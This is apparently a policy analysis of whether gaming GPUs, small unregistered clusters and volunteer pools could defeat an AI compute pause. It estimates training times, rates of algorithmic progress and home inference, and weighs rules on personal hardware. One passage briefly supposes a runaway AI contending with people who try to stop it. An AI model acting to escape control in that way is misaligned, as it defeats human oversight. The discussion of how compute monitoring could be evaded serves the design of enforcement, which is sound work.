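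The high case would match those runs in under ten months. It needs as many cards as Ethereum mining may have had at its peak, all fast recent models and nearly all running day and night. Owners would be unlikely to do that without payment. It also needs either well over 100,000 replicas or a much longer pipeline, and nobody has trained a model either way.

The high case has almost 600 times the throughput of the low one, mostly because it has more cards. Recruiting ten million owners instead of a hundred thousand multiplies throughput by 100, though the larger replica penalty offsets some of that gain. Better engineering could raise utilisation or reduce the replica penalty, each perhaps by a factor of a few.

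Far fewer data-centre chips could train at least as fast. If 1% of Nvidia's older H100s and H200s, or 36,000 chips, ended up in unregistered groups of 16, each group would have just enough memory to train a 72-billion-parameter model by itself. The pool would therefore hold only about 2,250 copies of the model. Running all the time, but otherwise under the same assumptions, these chips would train at least twice as fast as the million gaming cards.

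### Testing the 90 to 99% target

Switching off every industrial chip would miss Buterin's target if compute is measured by nominal speed, because gaming GPUs make up about a fifth of the world's total. The cut in effective compute would be much deeper. For leakage to exceed 1% of the total, gaming GPUs would have to do as much useful work as about 400,000 H100s in data centres, or 1% of the industrial stock. That would require 4% of their nominal speed on the middle estimate of the gaming stock, or 1.3% on the highest. The pool of a million cards would do only as much useful work as about 3,600 H100s, so a pause with that much leakage would still remove 99.99% of effective compute.

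A single training run could hardly break the 99% target. About 57% of all gaming GPUs would have to take part at the middle case's sevenfold penalty. But a pool that large would have more than a million replicas, which would raise the penalty to about fifteenfold by Epoch AI's extrapolation. Even if all 200 million GPUs joined and half were always online, they would be equivalent to about 290,000 H100s, short of the 400,000 needed. On the highest estimate of how many gaming GPUs exist, the run would need about 40% of owners, or about 125 million people.

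The target is easier to break if owners work on many separate projects, because small runs have few replicas. With eight replicas per run, about 12% of gaming GPUs would be enough. Running finished models has no replica penalty, so 8% would be enough, or about 16 million cards in use half the time. That is eight times the number of machines in Folding@home, but the cards' owners would not need to coordinate.

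## What leaked compute could build during a pause of one or two years

A pool of gaming cards far too slow to train the world's best model could still reproduce an older one, and it could run finished models from its first day. Whether leakage defeats a pause depends on what governments want it to prevent. They might want to stop anyone from building models more capable than today's best, to keep existing capabilities from reaching more people, or to reduce the total work AI does. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a forum post that presents the paper *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size below which training runs are too small to police.

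The table shows how long the three pools estimated in the previous section would take to perform as many useful operations as some well-known training runs. Rahman collects the training compute figures for DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B and GPT-5. The figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are estimates from outside OpenAI.

| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | 100,000 cards (low case) | 1 million cards (middle case) | 10 million cards (high case) |
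|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's cap | 10^24 | 9 months | 11 days | 12 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.5 years | 5 weeks | 2 days |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 16 years | 7.5 months | 10 days |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 29 years | 13 months | 18 days |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 50 years | 23 months | 1 month |
| Grok 4 | about 6 × 10^26 | over 400 years | 18 years | 9.5 months |

### Going beyond the frontier

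With the training methods available when the pause begins, a million cards could not train a record-breaking model within two years. They would need 18 years to match Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025. If the largest runs kept growing about fivefold a year, a rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also gives, they would have reached about 2 × 10^27 FLOP by autumn 2026. Even the ten million fast cards in the high case would need more than two and a half years to match that.

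A pool's models would also be worse than these operation counts imply, because limited memory on each device means the pool has to train a model that is too small for the amount of data. In Rahman's simulation of scattered data-centre chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP produces a model only about as good as one from a centralised run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP that balances model size and data well.

### Copying what already exists

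A pause meant to keep existing capabilities from spreading would be much easier to undermine. The middle pool would exceed GPT-4's training compute in under eight months and GPT-5's in just under two years. Kryś and colleagues list this kind of proliferation among the main risks of decentralised training.

But much of the proliferation happened before any pause. Llama 3.1-405B took almost twice as much compute to train as GPT-4, and anyone can download it. Nobody needs a million gaming cards to get a model that Meta has already published, and a pause can't withdraw the copies already released. A pause can now only limit the spread of capabilities found solely in closed models.

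The open-weight lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an equally good downloadable one, can be short. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an opinion piece in its newsletter, says that the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute. If the lag is about six months when a pause begins, the pause can keep only the capabilities that closed models gained in the previous six months out of public hands.

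That half-year could still matter. The same piece describes the fear that soon after frontier models become good enough to help novices make biological weapons, novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves. If a dangerous ability appeared in a closed model just before the pause, the risk would depend on how quickly the cost of copying it fell.

### How quickly training gets cheaper

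Researchers find better methods and data every year, so the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. Three estimates of the rate differ by a factor of twenty.

The compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell by a factor of about three each year from 2012 to 2023, according to a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. The estimate covers only pretraining.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about sixfold. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, then fitted the relation

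capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much ability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, each trained at several sizes with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. Raising capability by that much through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much.

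The result depends on the accuracy of k, which is based on twelve models. Across the three families, the estimates range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. Ho and colleagues also assume that methods improve at the same rate for small and large runs, but they did not have enough data to test this.

The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who also helped draft the treaty. Scher chose several levels of ability and measured how fast the minimum compute used to train a model to each level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. His overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

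The compute needed to reach a given capability can fall quickly. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on most tests, and took a tenth of the compute, which put it below the treaty's cap. But comparing models this way can be misleading. Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach one of the higher capability levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. As *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* concedes, nobody discovered a tenfold efficiency gain that week; Grok 3 had just used much more compute than it needed to reach that level.

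Scher's estimate also measures progress in catching up with existing models, not in surpassing them. Catching up is easier because a developer can use the best existing model to write training data for a smaller one (distillation), and because everyone knows that the goal is reachable. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a known level of ability but doesn't by itself advance the frontier. Rates of 16- to 60-fold are therefore relevant to matching existing models. A rate of 3- to 6-fold is a better guide to progress beyond them, although the newsletter gives 10-fold as a guess.

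### What better methods add to a fixed pool

If training methods become three times as efficient each year, one operation after two years achieves as much as nine did at the start. At six times a year, it achieves as much as 36. But multiplying a pool's two years of computation by 9 or 36 would overstate what it could train, because the better methods arrive late. Its organisers would have to either start at once with the old methods or wait for better ones and have less time left to train.

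When the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the best time to start is when 1/ln(g) years of the pause remain. That is 11 months before the end if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and about seven months if it falls sixfold. The table gives the best result for the middle pool of a million cards, converted to the equivalent number of operations on the first day of the pause.

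| Yearly fall in compute needed | One-year pause (FLOP) | Two-year pause (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 6-fold | 4 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 10-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 20-fold | 8 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^27 |

Better methods hardly help in a one-year pause, since even 20-fold progress leaves the pool far below the 2 × 10^27 FLOP estimated for autumn 2026. In a two-year pause, sixfold progress still leaves the pool at an eighth of that amount, but 20-fold progress brings it almost up to it. Most of the risk therefore comes in the second year, and only if methods improve much faster than the frontier estimates suggest.

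Matching an existing model is easier because progress made before the pause also reduces the compute needed. If that requirement falls sixfold a year, matching Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, would take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP by October 2026. A million cards could perform that much computation in two years, even if nobody found another improvement.

### Whether progress would continue without large clusters

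All these rates come from years when the largest training runs kept growing. A pause would stop those runs, and some of the progress might stop too.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without the main inventions of the period. Those inventions, together with gains reported in other papers, explained less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. The rest seemed to come mostly from two changes that help more as training runs get larger: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data.

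The transformer's advantage over the older design grew from about 8-fold at an easy error target to 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute. Later refinements to the transformer helped, but their benefit did not grow with scale. If much of the measured progress comes from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, there would be much less progress on a pool with fixed hardware.

Epoch AI's newsletter converts these results into a gain of about 2.2-fold a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, the middle pool's best result after two years would be about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, hardly more than it would be with no progress. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the conversion extrapolates across five orders of magnitude.

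Pool organisers would also struggle to test new ideas. The newsletter quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A company with a large cluster can test an idea at increasing scales before committing to it, but a pool would have to divert compute from its only large run for each such test.

However, in the year before the newsletter appeared, models improved without much growth in training compute, which its author attributes mainly to better data. Filtering text, writing practice problems and checking answers depend more on people and finished models than on large clusters, and those people and models would still be available during a pause. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that research on algorithms is intellectual work that AI may automate relatively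 early. It concludes that officials would need to monitor more hardware over time, or monitor a lot of it from the start.

Distillation would continue for a while during a pause and could bring small models close to the old frontier, but without new frontier models they would have nothing better to copy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts an estimate that running a model of given ability gets about three times more efficient each year, and attributes most of this to companies distilling ever-better frontier models into smaller ones. Buterin's switch would limit distillation more than the draft treaty, because it would also shut down the closed models that serve as teachers, which the treaty would let keep running.

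A pool trying to pass the frontier seems more likely to make twofold or threefold progress a year than sixfold. The faster rates are plausible for a pool trying to copy an existing model, as long as a good teacher model is available.

### Generating attempts on 800 nodes

Scattered machines are much better suited to reinforcement learning than to pretraining. A decentralised run repeats four steps:

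1. The organisers send the current model to every contributor.
2. Each contributor's machine uses it to attempt problems, writing out its reasoning as it goes (a reasoning trace).
3. A program scores the attempts.
4. A smaller group of chips adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely, and the organisers send out the new version.

Prime Intellect used this arrangement for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI described in December 2025 as the largest decentralised reinforcement-learning run to date. More than 800 nodes generated attempts at problems to improve QwQ-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The software discarded any group of attempts that all scored the same, because the model learns nothing from comparing them. Each update therefore needed more attempts, and the contributors used four times as much compute as the chips that updated the model.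 About 80% of the compute went to work that each machine can do on its own.

Contributors download much more data than they upload. Each trace they send back is a few dozen kilobytes of text, so a slow upload is no obstacle. A new version of the model is about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and takes 43 minutes to download at 200 megabits per second, but contributors can keep working with the old version while it downloads.

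The remaining fifth of the work is harder to distribute. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, updating a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 512 gigabytes of memory, or more than twenty of the largest common gaming cards joined by fast links. A node can also be a small cluster, so 800 nodes may represent more hardware than 800 gaming PCs. Prime Intellect trained a larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central facility.

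The draft treaty caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP. Chips run inefficiently when generating text, but even at a tenth of the utilisation assumed for training, a million cards would reach that cap in less than two days.

### Running finished models at home

Inference avoids nearly all the losses from pooling machines if the model fits on one machine. If half the machines go offline, the other half still run at full speed.

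Memory is the main limit on which models a home machine can run and how fast. A 32-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes when each parameter is stored in 4 bits, which lowers its quality somewhat. The graphics card has to read every parameter the model uses for each token, so a card that reads 500 gigabytes a second can produce at most about 30 tokens a second with this model. Qwen3-30B-A3B takes nearly as much space but uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so its limit is about ten times higher. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fits on a card with 16 gigabytes. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, it does substantially better than GPT-3 on a standard knowledge test, although both used about the same training compute. Most gaming cards have 12 gigabytes or less and would need a still smaller model. These three open-weight models date from 2025, so they set a lower limit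 on what a home machine with enough memory can run in late 2026.

If a million owners of suitable cards each ran one copy half the time, about 500,000 copies would be running at any moment. Whether that defeats a pause depends on how governments measure AI activity. Those copies would use a tiny share of the world's compute. By the last section's estimates, leakage would exceed 1% only if about 8% of gaming GPUs ran models half the time, and 10% only if about 80% did. A 90% cut in AI activity would therefore hold under almost any use of home machines, and a 99% cut would hold unless tens of millions of people took part. But if the danger lies in the number of copies of one harmful model, 500,000 is a lot, and no rule for industrial chips would reduce that number.

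### Whether post-training could pass the frontier

A pool could start from an open-weight model that a company has already trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and use its own hardware only for post-training.

Post-training has produced large gains before. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 50 with its reasoning mode and 41 without it on the index that Scher used. Epoch AI's newsletter cites estimates that early reasoning methods improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, and that a single post-training invention is usually equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that a trained model also performs better when it uses more computation on each answer.

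The scores of Ho and colleagues give a rough estimate of how long a pool would need. The frontier has been rising by 0.55 points a year, so open-weight models that are six months behind have about 0.28 points to make up. With training compute held constant, better methods add about 0.3 points a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). At that rate, open-weight models would catch up with the halted frontier in about 11 months, with a range of seven months to nearly three years.

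This is probably too fast. The 0.3 points include better pretraining, which nobody can apply to an existing model. The companies have also taken the first big gain from reasoning training, and most new open-weight models already include it. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, so a pool might pass the frontier there and stay behind elsewhere. INTELLECT-2 is evidence that scattered machines can do this work at a modest scale, but nobody has used them to overtake the best closed models.

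A project using leaked compute looks unlikely to pass the frontier in every area within a year. Over two years, a well-organised project that starts from the best open-weight model has a better chance than any project that pretrains on gaming cards. A government that wants to stop new frontier models should therefore worry more about which weights companies publish before the pause than about the number of gaming PCs.

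### A 10- to 100-fold cut

Buterin claims that reducing compute by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide a fast-moving contest between a runaway AI and the people trying to stop it. The measured trends show no sign of a threshold in that range. With Ho and colleagues' average value of k, cutting training compute to a tenth lowers a model's score by about 0.39 points, and cutting it to a hundredth lowers the score by 0.77. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 differ by 1.05 points. At the frontier's usual pace, these cuts equal about 8 and 17 months of progress.

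A 17-month delay is useful and about as long as the pause itself, but a model that far behind a dangerous one may still be dangerous. Whether it is depends on how far frontier models had passed the danger point when the pause began, which no benchmark measures.

His claim is stronger for the case he has in mind, an AI that already exists. With a hundredth of the hardware, each copy would be as capable as before, but there would be only a hundredth as many copies, or each would have far less time to think. People defending themselves with AI would lose hardware too, though they have other means of defence, such as unplugging computers. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over its predecessor grew with scale, which lends some support to his view that compute matters most in the early stages of a new approach.

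### Five years from supercomputer to laptop

For running models, Buterin's five-year estimate looks too long. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 21.5 on Scher's index. By July 2025, 28 months later, EXAONE 4.0 had scored at least 25 with only 1.2 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter it takes up 0.6 gigabytes, which fits on any laptop. One commenter on Scher's post could not explain the result, and Scher acknowledges that the index favours recent models, whose developers knew which kinds of tasks to prepare for. Few people would trust a model that small to replace GPT-4 in general use. Stronger evidence comes from larger models that still fit on a good gaming card, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which beat a model from the previous year that was more than twice its size.

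One ordinary gaming card probably won't be able to train a model as capable as GPT-4 within five years. At 30% of its nominal speed, such a card performs about 1.3 × 10^20 operations in 100 days, and training GPT-4 took 160,000 times as many. To close that gap in five years, the compute needed to train such a model would have to fall 11-fold every year. If it fell sixfold a year, closing the gap would take nearly seven years, and if it fell threefold, about eleven. Faster cards would shorten both times.

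If the best models that laptops can run are 28 months behind the frontier, then at the end of a two-year pause laptops would run models as good as the best from about four months before it began. If governments extended the pause by four months, laptops would match the best models from when the pause began, provided that small models kept improving without better ones to learn from.

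## Whether personal GPUs need regulating and whether people would accept it

Governments would need to regulate personal GPUs only if those GPUs caused significant leakage that no other rule could stop. Leakage could come from a buyer who fills a hall with gaming cards, from clusters of data-centre chips too small to require registration, from thousands of people who pool their PCs, or from individuals who run or adjust published models at home. Most rules affect only one or two of these sources, and some rules on gaming cards don't apply to home users.

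The nearest evidence on whether people would accept rules on personal GPUs comes from earlier attempts to restrict, track or slow down chips, mostly for reasons other than an AI pause.

### How many gaming cards make 16 H100s

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts a group of chips as a covered cluster if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed (15,824 trillion operations per second) or memory (1,280 gigabytes). The treaty's definition of an AI chip includes hardware made for another purpose that owners can repurpose effectively, so gaming cards count.

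Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, performs about 419 trillion 16-bit operations per second in its fastest mode and has 32 gigabytes of memory, so 38 of them would pass the speed limit and 41 would pass the memory limit. In the slower mode that training usually requires, 38 cards are only about as fast as eight H100s, but the treaty's formula appears to count the faster mode. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) treats 100 high-end gaming cards from the previous generation as equal to 33 H100s, which puts the threshold at about 48 cards.

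A gamer with two RTX 5090s has about 5% of the permitted speed. A university laboratory with five eight-card workstations would be over the limit, as would an animation studio with twenty two-card machines in its render farm. At the launch price of $2,000 a card, the 38 cards needed to reach the limit cost $76,000. The drafters' reassurance that very few individuals own 16 H100s is based on a price of $500,000. It is weaker for gaming cards, but nearly everyone would still be under the limit.

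The memory limit matters more for slower cards. It would take over 300 RTX 3060s, the most common model among Steam users, to exceed the speed limit, but only 107, at 12 gigabytes each, to exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Desktop AI machines would reach it with far fewer units. Apple has sold the Mac Studio with up to 512 gigabytes, so three in one house, which cost about $30,000 together, would exceed the limit while being much slower than a single H100. The draft limits "accelerator memory" without saying whether that includes memory a graphics processor shares with the rest of the computer. If it does, the rule would affect hobbyists whom the drafters say they want to leave alone.

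The treaty treats machines in the same building as one cluster, no matter who owns them, so a student residence where 107 people have 12-gigabyte gaming cards would also count. Baker and colleagues avoid this by counting machines together only if a single entity controls them, and the treaty could easily do the same.

### From no rule to a ban

| Rule | Leakage it could stop | Who would bear the burden | Does it work on hardware already sold? |
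|---|---|---|---|
| No rule for individuals | None | Nobody | – |
| Records of bulk purchases | New halls of gaming cards | Distributors, studios, PC builders | No |
| Registration of clusters by speed | Large halls; small data-centre clusters above the threshold | Laboratories, render farms, small AI firms | Yes, if owners report it or inspectors find it |
| A memory limit as well | Clusters of many slow cards | The same groups, and perhaps owners of desktop AI machines | Yes, on the same condition |
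| Controls built into new chips | Pools and home use, if the controls hold | Everyone who buys a card | No |
| A ban on large private holdings | Any private cluster above the limit | Small firms and a few hobbyists | Yes, if owners give it up or move it |

Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer GPUs if they made reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness for large-scale computing and prevent stockpiling. They expect data-centre inspections and intelligence agencies to notice quickly if a state or a large company used gaming cards on a large scale. Criminals could still run and fine-tune models on small numbers of cards, but Aarne and Petrie think secure hardware would probably keep criminals from getting a powerful model's parameters. That protection would not apply to open-weight models, whose parameters are already public.

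**Records of bulk purchases.** Aarne and Petrie suggest that officials could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers. The draft treaty goes further and would have governments make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. Three RTX 5090s exceed that, so a threshold meant for data-centre chips would include some purchases by enthusiasts. A threshold of 20 cards would exempt almost all gamers and still miss few serious stockpilers.

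Scher and colleagues considered registering and tracking every such sale but left this out, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain once governments have catalogued the clusters. That may be true of H100s, but there are probably around 200 million gaming GPUs outside any catalogue. Sales records would reveal a buyer gathering thousands of new cards, but not a pool of owners who each bought one to play games.

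**Registration of clusters.** This rule covers old hardware as well as new, but finding owners who do not report is much harder. *How to Catch a GPU* puts the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Thirty-eight RTX 5090s draw about 22 kilowatts, less than 1/400 of that. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and leave fewer public records.

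*How to Catch a GPU* argues that inspectors need to search for hidden clusters only when an agreement begins, provided that officials track every new chip from the factory. The paper considers only AI accelerators and leaves consumer cards to later research. Exempting consumer cards would undermine its argument, because 47 million new desktop cards would enter circulation untracked each year. Tracking them all would solve that problem but would require registering ordinary gamers.

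Still, the most useful unregistered hardware may be AI chips rather than gaming cards. According to the same paper, Epoch AI could not trace 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents of AI chips to a particular company at the end of 2025. About 1.1 million of them were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Since a few tens of thousands of such chips could outperform a million gaming cards, officials with limited time should look for the AI chips first.

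The 16-H100 threshold also suits the treaty's general cap of 10^24 FLOP much better than its post-training cap of 10^23. By the drafters' figures, a cluster of that size would need two years to reach the general cap but only 73 days to reach the post-training cap. A cluster small enough to stay unregistered could therefore break the post-training cap five times in a year. The threshold would have to fall to about 1.6 H100-equivalents for breaking that cap to take two years, and a person would then have to register on buying a fourth RTX 5090.

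The post-training of published models is a better argument for regulating personal hardware than the fear of a vast pool of gaming PCs. If such post-training is dangerous and hardware rules have to prevent it, those rules must cover some personal workstations. A government unwilling to regulate those workstations would have to control which models people can get.

Controls built into new chips could check a card's location, block certain work or turn the card off remotely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes location checks for exported chips and tamper protection for data centres, where an operator can give inspectors access. Baker and colleagues point out that unless such a control is fully tamper-proof, someone has to inspect a random sample of the chips for signs of interference. Because gaming cards are kept by their owners, inspecting them would mean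 visiting people's homes.

Baker and colleagues also doubt that the controls would hold. They describe the record of hardware security features as mixed at best, and note that individual researchers on small budgets have defeated leading companies' features in several cases. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware after selling it.

Even perfect controls on new GPUs would come too late for a short pause. Consumers buy about 63 million gaming GPUs a year, including those in laptops, and the existing stock is 200 million. If every new GPU had a control from the first day and replaced an old one, about 74 million uncontrolled GPUs would remain after two years. A pool of a million cards would need only one in 74 of those. Replacing the whole stock at the average 2025 price of a desktop card would cost nearly $150 billion. Aarne and Petrie call a recall impractical and conclude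 that restrictions on new consumer chips would do too little to justify the costs.

They suggest a milder measure, a small tax on consumer chips that can run any program or have very fast network links. This would encourage manufacturers to sell more machines like games consoles, which run little except approved software. People would accept the tax more readily than a remote switch, but it would have little effect within two years.

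**A ban on large private holdings.** Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a limit, eight unmonitored H100s, would allow a person to keep 18 RTX 5090s if it applied to speed. Rather than confiscate small clusters above the treaty's threshold, governments might require owners to move them into a monitored data centre, where the owners could keep using them remotely. The treaty's drafters do not consider this onerous, because many firms already rent computers that way. A render farm could probably manage, but it would be harder for a laboratory that handles private medical data or a business whose staff need the cards in their desktop machines. The drafters add that the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, which requires it to pay compensation.

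### Rules that leave owners alone

Baker and colleagues designed a system for checking large AI projects without entering homes. Inspectors would have to confirm four things:

1. Declared computing work is what its owner claims.
2. That work complies with the rules.
3. Known data centres do no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody controls a large hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of AI chips, that could break the rules.

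Six largely independent methods could each help with all four. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and staff interviews. Each method has weaknesses, so inspectors would combine several. Whistleblower programmes need little new technology, but the technical methods still need years of development and testing.

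None of this requires controlling home computers, but the system can enforce only a fairly loose pause. It covers projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly because a lower limit would intrude on consumer hardware. At 30% of nominal speed, 2,000 H100s would perform about 4.6 × 10^24 operations in three months, nearly five times the draft treaty's cap. To enforce the cap itself, a government needs more precise methods and must look at smaller clusters.

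*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops one of the technical methods further. The method would monitor the link between a data centre and the outside world, but finding undeclared hardware would require other methods. Monitoring could still help to limit pools, because the best internet training runs so far relied on data-centre chips, and a monitored link could make it harder for a registered site to contribute to such a run secretly.

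**Organisers.** Baker and colleagues count scattered machines as one cluster when a single entity controls them, so their rules could cover a large pool without placing any duty on the people who lend their PCs. The pool of a million gaming cards would do as much useful work as about 3,600 H100s, which is enough to qualify. Its organisers would have to declare it, and a government could order them to stop.

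A rule like this would work whatever hardware the members owned and whenever they bought it. It would burden only a few start-ups and open-source projects, and it would be easier to enforce than most rules on AI, because nobody can recruit a million people secretly and any of them could report the project. Enforcement would be harder against the fully peer-to-peer network that Kryś and colleagues worry about, which would have no organiser. Governments could still act against the people who publish and maintain its software, but this would be slower and would raise questions about free speech.

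Two of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* would require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers. If such a rule covered pools of personal computers, it would stop an AI firm from renting thousands of gaming PCs through an intermediary. It wouldn't affect unpaid volunteers, but a volunteer pool would probably be much smaller than a paid one. Banning payment for unapproved training would therefore greatly reduce the size of the largest likely pool.

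**Published models.** Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They accept that nobody can stop people from using those whose parameters are public, but they think governments can stop people from modifying them heavily. The 73-day calculation makes this doubtful unless governments lower the thresholds or regulate publication.

If governments restricted the release of new model parameters before a pause began, home users would have weaker models to run and adjust. The restriction would apply to a few dozen developers rather than to GPU owners. It would also leave large companies in sole control of the most capable models, which is the concentration of power that Buterin wants to avoid. People who value personal GPUs for private, independent use of AI might dislike this more than having to fill out a registration form.

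The need for regulation and people's tolerance of it conflict most over home use of published models. Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers or interviews would reveal small-scale use, since so few people know about it, and power sensors would miss it because it falls within their margin of error. They think only security features inside chips, or devices attached to them, might detect it. If running a published model at home ever became seriously dangerous, the detection methods people would tolerate most easily wouldn't work.

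### What people have accepted so far

The United States has already put a top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, under export control. It did so in October 2023, when it tightened its limits on chips for China using the same kind of speed measure as the draft treaty. Nvidia then made a slightly slower version, the RTX 4090 D, for Chinese customers. Aarne and Petrie think the 2023 rules defined the relevant chips successfully, though widespread smuggling replaced the legal workarounds used under the earlier rules.

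The case shows that a government can use technical criteria to restrict some consumer GPUs and not others. It is weaker evidence on whether people would accept regulation of their own GPUs, because the burden fell on buyers abroad. Americans could still buy an RTX 4090 without registering it or telling anyone how they used it.

In February 2021, Nvidia released the RTX 3060, a consumer card, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at Ethereum mining. It later extended the limiter to other new models. Many gamers welcomed this because miners were buying up the cards they wanted. But within weeks, Nvidia mistakenly released a driver that removed the limiter from the RTX 3060, and by May 2022 mining software had restored full speed. Ethereum abandoned mining that September, and Nvidia dropped the limiter soon afterwards.

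Owners accepted the mining limiter because it restricted something most of them never did and was meant to make cards cheaper. An AI limiter would have neither advantage. Modern games use small neural networks to sharpen images and generate extra frames, so restricting the underlying arithmetic could slow the games down. The mining limiter also had no effect on cards that miners already owned, and any control on new chips would have the same weakness.

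Remote controls have met much stronger opposition, even on data-centre chips. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a report that China's cyber regulator had met Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied. An international pause needs China, and the incident suggests that a major power would not accept a shutdown switch it believed a rival could use.

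In its reply, Nvidia also urged American policymakers to drop proposals for tracking or disabling chips through hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares such controls to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device that gave the American government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and Nvidia argues that the mere existence of government access undermined people's trust. The company accepts features such as remote wiping on a phone, but only as optional software that the user controls.

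Nvidia has a commercial interest in reassuring Chinese customers, and part of its argument is about secret controls, whereas Buterin's switch would be public. But Nvidia also objects to any control that creates a single point of failure, which his switch would do because any one of the signing bodies could stop every machine. So the company that would have to install the switch in most industrial chips already opposes the idea. Extending the switch to gaming cards would add millions of gamers to the opposition.

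The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, is narrower. As introduced, it would require chips in certain export-control categories to have a way to verify their location before export. Those categories can include the fastest gaming cards, so some exported cards might need a location check, but cards sold and used within the United States would not. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes another American proposal from 2025 that combined location checks with a restriction on starting up AI chips, to prevent smuggling into China.

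The closest thing to a pause in American legislation would not restrict home computers. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders introduced in March and announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres but let existing sites keep running. The moratorium would last until Congress explicitly ended it and had passed laws on matters such as approving AI products before release, protecting workers and keeping electricity bills down.

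The bill covers a site if one owner, or a group under common control, uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define. It also covers any site that has a maximum power above 20 megawatts and either very dense server racks or liquid cooling. Twenty megawatts is far more than a liquid-cooled gaming PC uses, and is enough for roughly 20,000 H100s, over a thousand times the draft treaty's threshold.

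The bill's export rules, by contrast, apply to almost any product that contains a computer chip, which would include gaming cards and laptops, but only when the product is meant for an AI data centre or for training or running AI at scale. An exporter could still sell a graphics card to a foreign gamer, but perhaps not a shipment of cards to a company building a training pool. This is a useful model for regulating consumer hardware because it restricts certain uses without restricting ordinary ownership.

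Even so, the bill has made little progress. The Senate referred it to a committee in March, and the House did the same with an identical bill in June (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Local restrictions have been more successful. More than 100 communities have adopted moratoriums on data centres and 12 states are considering them, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports a proposal in Baltimore to stop new developments of 10 megawatts or more for a year.

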